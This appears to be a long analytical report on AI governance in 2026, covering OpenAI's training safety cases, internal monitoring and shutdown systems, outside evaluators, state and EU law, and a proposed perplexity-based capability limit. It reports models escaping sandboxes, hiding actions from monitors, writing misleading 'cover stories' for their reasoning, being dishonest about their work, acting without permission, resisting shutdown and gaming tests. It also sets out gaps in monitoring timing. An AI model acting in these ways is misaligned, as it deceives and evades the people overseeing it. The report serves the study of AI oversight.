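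A colleague would write a dissent report identifying weaknesses in the safety case, and the team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. These details come from the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, which adds that the leader of a run would answer for its safety in performance reviews. If someone later found a flaw that undermined the case, OpenAI would have to be ready to pause every run that relied on it. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause, publish its findings and tell any outsiders affected as soon as possible.

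The individual veto is the strongest part of the scheme, since one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run that everyone else wants. But the reviewers are leaders who all depend on the company for their jobs and are responsible for its research programme. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims in a safety case, but no veto.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation. Engineers can test an aircraft's design and then build many copies of it. A model keeps changing during training, so evidence that a partly trained model behaves well may not apply to the finished one. Repeated tests during training help, but only if the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

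The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an independent commentary on the announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the field "miles ahead" of where it was. By late September OpenAI was implementing the guidelines and still working on a formal framework.

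The team's safety case would have to show that the run was under control, but not that a cheaper training method was a good thing to discover. American ethics boards similarly leave out the long-range effects of knowledge when they review research.

### Monitoring inside the company

Even a well-designed sandbox can fail, so OpenAI also watches what its models do. Under the system it described in August, small detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These search the model's actions and any visible reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

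OpenAI at first required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring every internal deployment in which a frontier model could use tools. A model also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release.

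The November rules also responded to the failed shutdown. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes Control Room, a system that can stop a research project's models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to provide a working off switch for each project.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system noticed a problem, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to decide whether the alert was false. If both steps took the full time, a model could act for an hour before anyone used the Control Room. The September model was flagged much sooner, but an agent working at computer speed can do a great deal in 15 minutes.

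### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

A company's own staff may miss a weakness or have reasons to play it down. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company and can examine its models before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, included them in his argument for slowing down, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

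METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

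That review is good evidence for using outside evaluators, because they found a gap in a system that the other safeguards depend on. It also shows how much access matters, since an evaluator who may look for faults but not confirm the repairs can only repeat the company's claim that it made them. An embedded evaluator could return to check the repairs, if the company had agreed to this in advance and could not end the arrangement after a critical report.

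On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor can tell a board that its company has broken its own rules, but the accord gives the auditor no power to stop the work.

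Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies' safety cases. They would also reduce the disadvantage to a company that takes more precautions than its rivals.

### Duties under state and EU law

Some legal duties already apply before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

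The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report certain lesser incidents within 15 days, but some count only if someone is hurt. A break-in that injured nobody would qualify mainly if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report a serious failure of containment.

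New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws make companies disclose how they control risk but don't require them to get permission before training a model.

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. The first exemption matters more to commercial developers because it can apply to models they intend to sell.

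The Act still covers development in some cases. A company that supplies one of the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from the model's development. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. These duties depend on supplying the model in Europe, so they are weakest for a model that a company never releases.

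OpenAI interprets its duties in a similarly limited way. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models that the company has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might get around oversight. The monitoring that OpenAI announced in November goes further, but no law requires the company to keep it.

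### What the rules leave alone

None of these measures requires a developer to stop making models more capable. OpenAI's August announcement was about keeping its safeguards ahead of its models. The company expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, it will need more capable models partly to contain the ones it already has. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wanted shared industry standards so that companies could keep developing stronger models without the more careful companies being penalised.

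OpenAI followed the same pattern when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission. The company continued the research and treated the bad results as a fault to correct through more training. It planned to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and to produce later versions of GPT-6 from it.

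OpenAI has accepted one limit on its aims, saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI models "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This content rule is conditional, and it would not stop research that people still directed.

### Whether anyone can contain the models

In November 2026, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees questioned whether better procedures would be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. The sources said these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, but others wanted their companies to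 stop training new models.

The objection is that the procedures depend on evidence a model might be able to fake. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a higher score. Staff have relied on the model's written reasoning to notice this, but some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". If so, the test results in a safety case might be excellent because the model had learned how to pass the tests.

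When OpenAI asked its agents to test its defences, they studied its systems and looked for a way out, and they succeeded even after the company had strengthened those systems. Biologists who followed the Asilomar rules, by contrast, could rely on weakened bacteria, which could not search for an escape. The agents' success makes the employees' fear more credible and shows that people can find some weaknesses first by letting a model attack a system under controlled conditions.

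Anonymous sources cannot show how many employees share these doubts. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article named none of its sources and included no reply from executives to the specific charge that they might put profit ahead of safety. But the sources may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, and they had seen models that outsiders could not test. Representative Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, said the public deserved to hear from them directly.

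One suggestion was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only products built on them, such as tools for mathematics or scientific research. Like other limits on release, this would do little to protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because employees can connect an internal model to the internet, company messages and the code for other systems. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use also carry risks.

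Anthropic agreed with part of the criticism. A spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to the pre-training delay. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply addresses the concern of the employees who think no available method can control the next models, since a slower schedule helps only if researchers find a better method in the extra time.

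### The case for procedure rules

The companies' approach has practical advantages over a ban on more capable models. Reviewers can ask whether a particular sandbox holds and whether anyone will notice if it fails. They don't have to define superintelligence or predict which experiment will lead to it. A company can also change its rules as evidence accumulates, and can tighten them after an accident without waiting for a new law. Existing models also need containment, whether or not anyone trains a stronger one.

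The rules have already had some effect. OpenAI gave up a release, found flaws in its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to models it had watched less closely. These are improvements, but most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI itself, and several followed failures that earlier safeguards should have prevented.

A strict safety-case rule could address the concerns of the employees who want training to stop. If nobody could argue convincingly that the next run was safe, reviewers would have to refuse it, and the rule would work as a ban until somebody found a solution. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. A reviewer who allows a run unless someone demonstrates a danger will approve far more runs than one who refuses until someone demonstrates control. A model that hides its reasoning makes both danger and control harder to demonstrate.

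OpenAI's guidelines put the burden on the team that wants to train, which is the safer choice, but they leave the decision to leaders who also have to compete with other companies. In the known cases where OpenAI lifted a pause, it had first repaired or strengthened its systems. A harder test of the vetoes would be a case where the sandbox and monitoring worked, but the model's behaviour was still suspect and the training team had no fix to offer.

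## A capability limit tied to progress in oversight

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on its website, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until researchers could understand and monitor AI models better. The limit would apply even to a developer whose safeguards all worked. The industry would set a first limit and state what it had to achieve before going further, then do the same for later limits.

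The limit is a content rule because it would stop developers from building a more capable model no matter how carefully they trained it. But the condition for lifting it concerns how people oversee models, which procedure rules usually cover. Pachocki's example of such a condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A safety case allows one company to continue once it has shown that its own run is under control. Under Pachocki's proposal, every developer, even a careful one, would have to wait for the same scientific advance.

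### What perplexity measures

Pachocki suggested basing the limit on perplexity, the score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text, together with other measurements. OpenAI calculates it on text that the model did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all N tokens:

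log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent in one place and 10 per cent in the next. The two losses are 0.69 and 2.30, the average is 1.50, and the perplexity is about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

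The table converts OpenAI's figures, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning. The third column gives the geometric mean probability of the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
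| 0.70 to 0.68 (expected) | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

These seemingly small changes multiply over a passage. The model at 0.76 would typically give a 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 would. In the range Pachocki expects next, the model would be about as uncertain at each token as someone guessing a coin toss.

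All the figures come from OpenAI's internal code. Code is more regular than most prose, so the same models would probably score worse on a novel. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be meaningless until developers agreed on which text to test models on. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on other material, but he wanted to publish the numbers OpenAI relies on most today.

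### What appeared at each level

Pachocki also reports that important cybersecurity abilities appeared once the score fell below 0.8. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He does not know what to expect between 0.70 and 0.68 either, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it.

The mathematical results seem to have impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after it switched to the model at 0.76, they began to be solved one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027. Better models would then find ways to train still better ones, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up. He concedes that pre-training research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which might slow such rapid progress.

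The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the account but doubts that it shows what caused the results. OpenAI improved many things at once, so perplexity could have fallen and mathematics improved without one causing the other. A limit that holds perplexity steady would prevent new abilities only if they depend on lowering it.

The unpredictability is a reason to stop early, because by the time a dangerous ability appears, the developer has already built the model that has it. It also makes the stopping point hard to choose. The evidence does not show that danger begins at 0.70 rather than 0.74, and Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

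### Comparing one developer's score with another's

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity, including the difficulty of comparing companies that use different training data and tests. How a model divides text into tokens also affects its score. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

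Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 760, but one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their log-perplexities, or average losses per token, are 0.76 and 0.58. The second model appears to have passed a limit of 0.70, although it predicts no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by the file's size in bytes would remove the difference.

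OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Manheim still thought that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair to them. His complaint is reasonable, but developers would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had already learned from and that did not resemble one company's data more than another's, which is probably harder than the arithmetic.

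Some of the doubts concern OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz says that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how its models divide text, and that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though he notes that OpenAI admits using a small amount of test data.

### Abilities gained after pre-training

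Training a model to reason before it answers can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz observes that the score in Pachocki's graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the first stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

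Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, asked whether OpenAI meant to leave all such training unrestricted. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover it, but he does not say which he would use. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) proposes testing whether a model completes tasks and stays within its permissions in an isolated environment, because a perplexity score cannot show what an agent will do with access to other software. Those tests measure dangerous behaviour more directly, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Developers would probably need both perplexity scores and behavioural tests.

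A perplexity limit does have an advantage over a compute threshold, which would weaken if developers found a training method that needed less computation. Under a perplexity limit, they would still have to stop at the same score. Microsoft may already have provided an example. In October its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees that the company had built a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computation, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he was right, a compute limit could have allowed the stronger model while blocking the weaker one.

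However, the team could still look for its method. Stein-Perlman's main objection is that such discoveries would accumulate while the limit was in force. Models might improve very suddenly when the limit ended, or when developers abandoned it after another country stole the methods. He would prefer to cap computing power, which would at least slow the larger experiments. But a cap would have to be very low to stop the team, which needs only eight chips.

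### Cheating and the unknown floor

This limit would reward developers for scoring badly on a test, whereas companies usually adjust their models to score well. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. Manheim replies that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agrees a company could deliberately worsen its score on a known dataset. An outside body could make this harder by running the test instead of the company and keeping the test text secret.

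No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what programmers write is impossible to predict, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss if that floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so equal steps between successive limits could permit increasingly large jumps in capability. The limits would have to be set closer together as models approached the floor, and small measurement errors would then matter more.

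### When developers could go further

Even a perfect measure of capability would determine only when to stop, not when to lift the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean a tool that researchers have built or one they have shown to work, and only the second would be a good reason to lift the limit.

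Researchers could test a new monitor by having a separate team train models to secretly misbehave, then counting how many the monitor caught. But the test would have to use models within the limit, while the monitor would be meant to oversee stronger ones, which might deceive people in ways the testers had not imagined.

Stein-Perlman believes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a strict condition for resuming would turn the limit into a ban of unknown length, while a loose one would let developers continue after inventing a tool that might not work. Pachocki's proposal therefore has to address who judges the evidence, and companies waiting to train their next models have an obvious interest in the answer.

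### Whether the figures help competitors

Developers usually keep such scores secret. Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thinks the need for common safety measures is more urgent.

In Bostrom's terms, the figures could be an idea hazard, though they are not much of a data hazard because they contain no training method. A rival learns from them that a score of 0.76 is possible, that it coincided with major mathematical results, and that OpenAI has recently made rapid progress in pre-training. A company that had been concentrating on reasoning might then move money and staff back to pre-training.

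How much this adds depends on what rivals already knew. They could see what OpenAI's released models could do, and Microsoft had privately compared its base model with OpenAI's before the figures came out. For most others, the news was probably a useful hint about where to invest. That is a drawback if the aim is to slow the race, but it seems small compared with the benefit of letting outsiders see how quickly the models are improving. If developers later needed to share more revealing measurements, they could give them to an auditor instead of publishing them.

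The advocate Nathan Calvin argues that OpenAI's decision to publish the numbers shows they cannot be very commercially sensitive. This goes a little too far, since OpenAI may have published them even if doing so hurt its business.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a broader case for slowing down. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his first essay proposed embedding evaluators, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls. The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law. He still opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

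Part of the outline is close to Pachocki's idea. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without an equivalent improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, but he proposes no values. His version would be harder for a company to abandon than an industry standard, because compliance would be compulsory. But it is less specific about what to measure than Pachocki's, which uses a number that developers already track.

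Amodei also proposes limiting research by the models themselves, which a perplexity limit would not restrict. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun to try a 14-day version, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A waiting period gives people time to examine a model, but it ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it, whereas Pachocki's limit would end only when monitoring had improved.

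Representative Casar and Amodei both called for a law, but they disagree over whether any safeguard could make the most powerful models acceptable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, told Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts.

OpenAI moved somewhat closer to Casar's position on the same day. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them warning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Pachocki's limit would rise when monitoring improved, but this one would also depend on how far human abilities had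 grown, so good monitoring alone might not raise it. Altman and Brockman kept Pachocki's approach to the first threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they still favoured perplexity, combined with other tests, and wanted the conditions for passing the threshold to focus on whether people could monitor the models.

### How other developers responded

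Microsoft gave the clearest support. The day after Pachocki's essay appeared, Suleyman reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, a perplexity of about 2.27. He said this was in the same range as the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores could be compared directly because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data and its model divided text in the same way. Suleyman promised to keep sharing results on a common test, but this is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop at a certain score.

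PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind responded less favorably, saying that a low score did not prove that a model was accurate. A week later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited its recent progress partly to AI models that help develop their successors, but said human oversight would remain essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

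Anthropic had not published comparable scores by the end of November. Mowshowitz notes that the company prefers tests of particular capabilities, but criticises it for not naming a specific alternative to perplexity. Securities rules may also explain its silence, because it had just sold shares to the public and the rules limited what it could say until 14 December. In its prospectus, the company also told investors that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

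The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (24 November 2026) reports that neither OpenAI's essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the proposal. Altman hopes discussions under the voluntary White House Accord will produce an agreement. OpenAI has not said that it would stop at a particular score if its rivals refused to.
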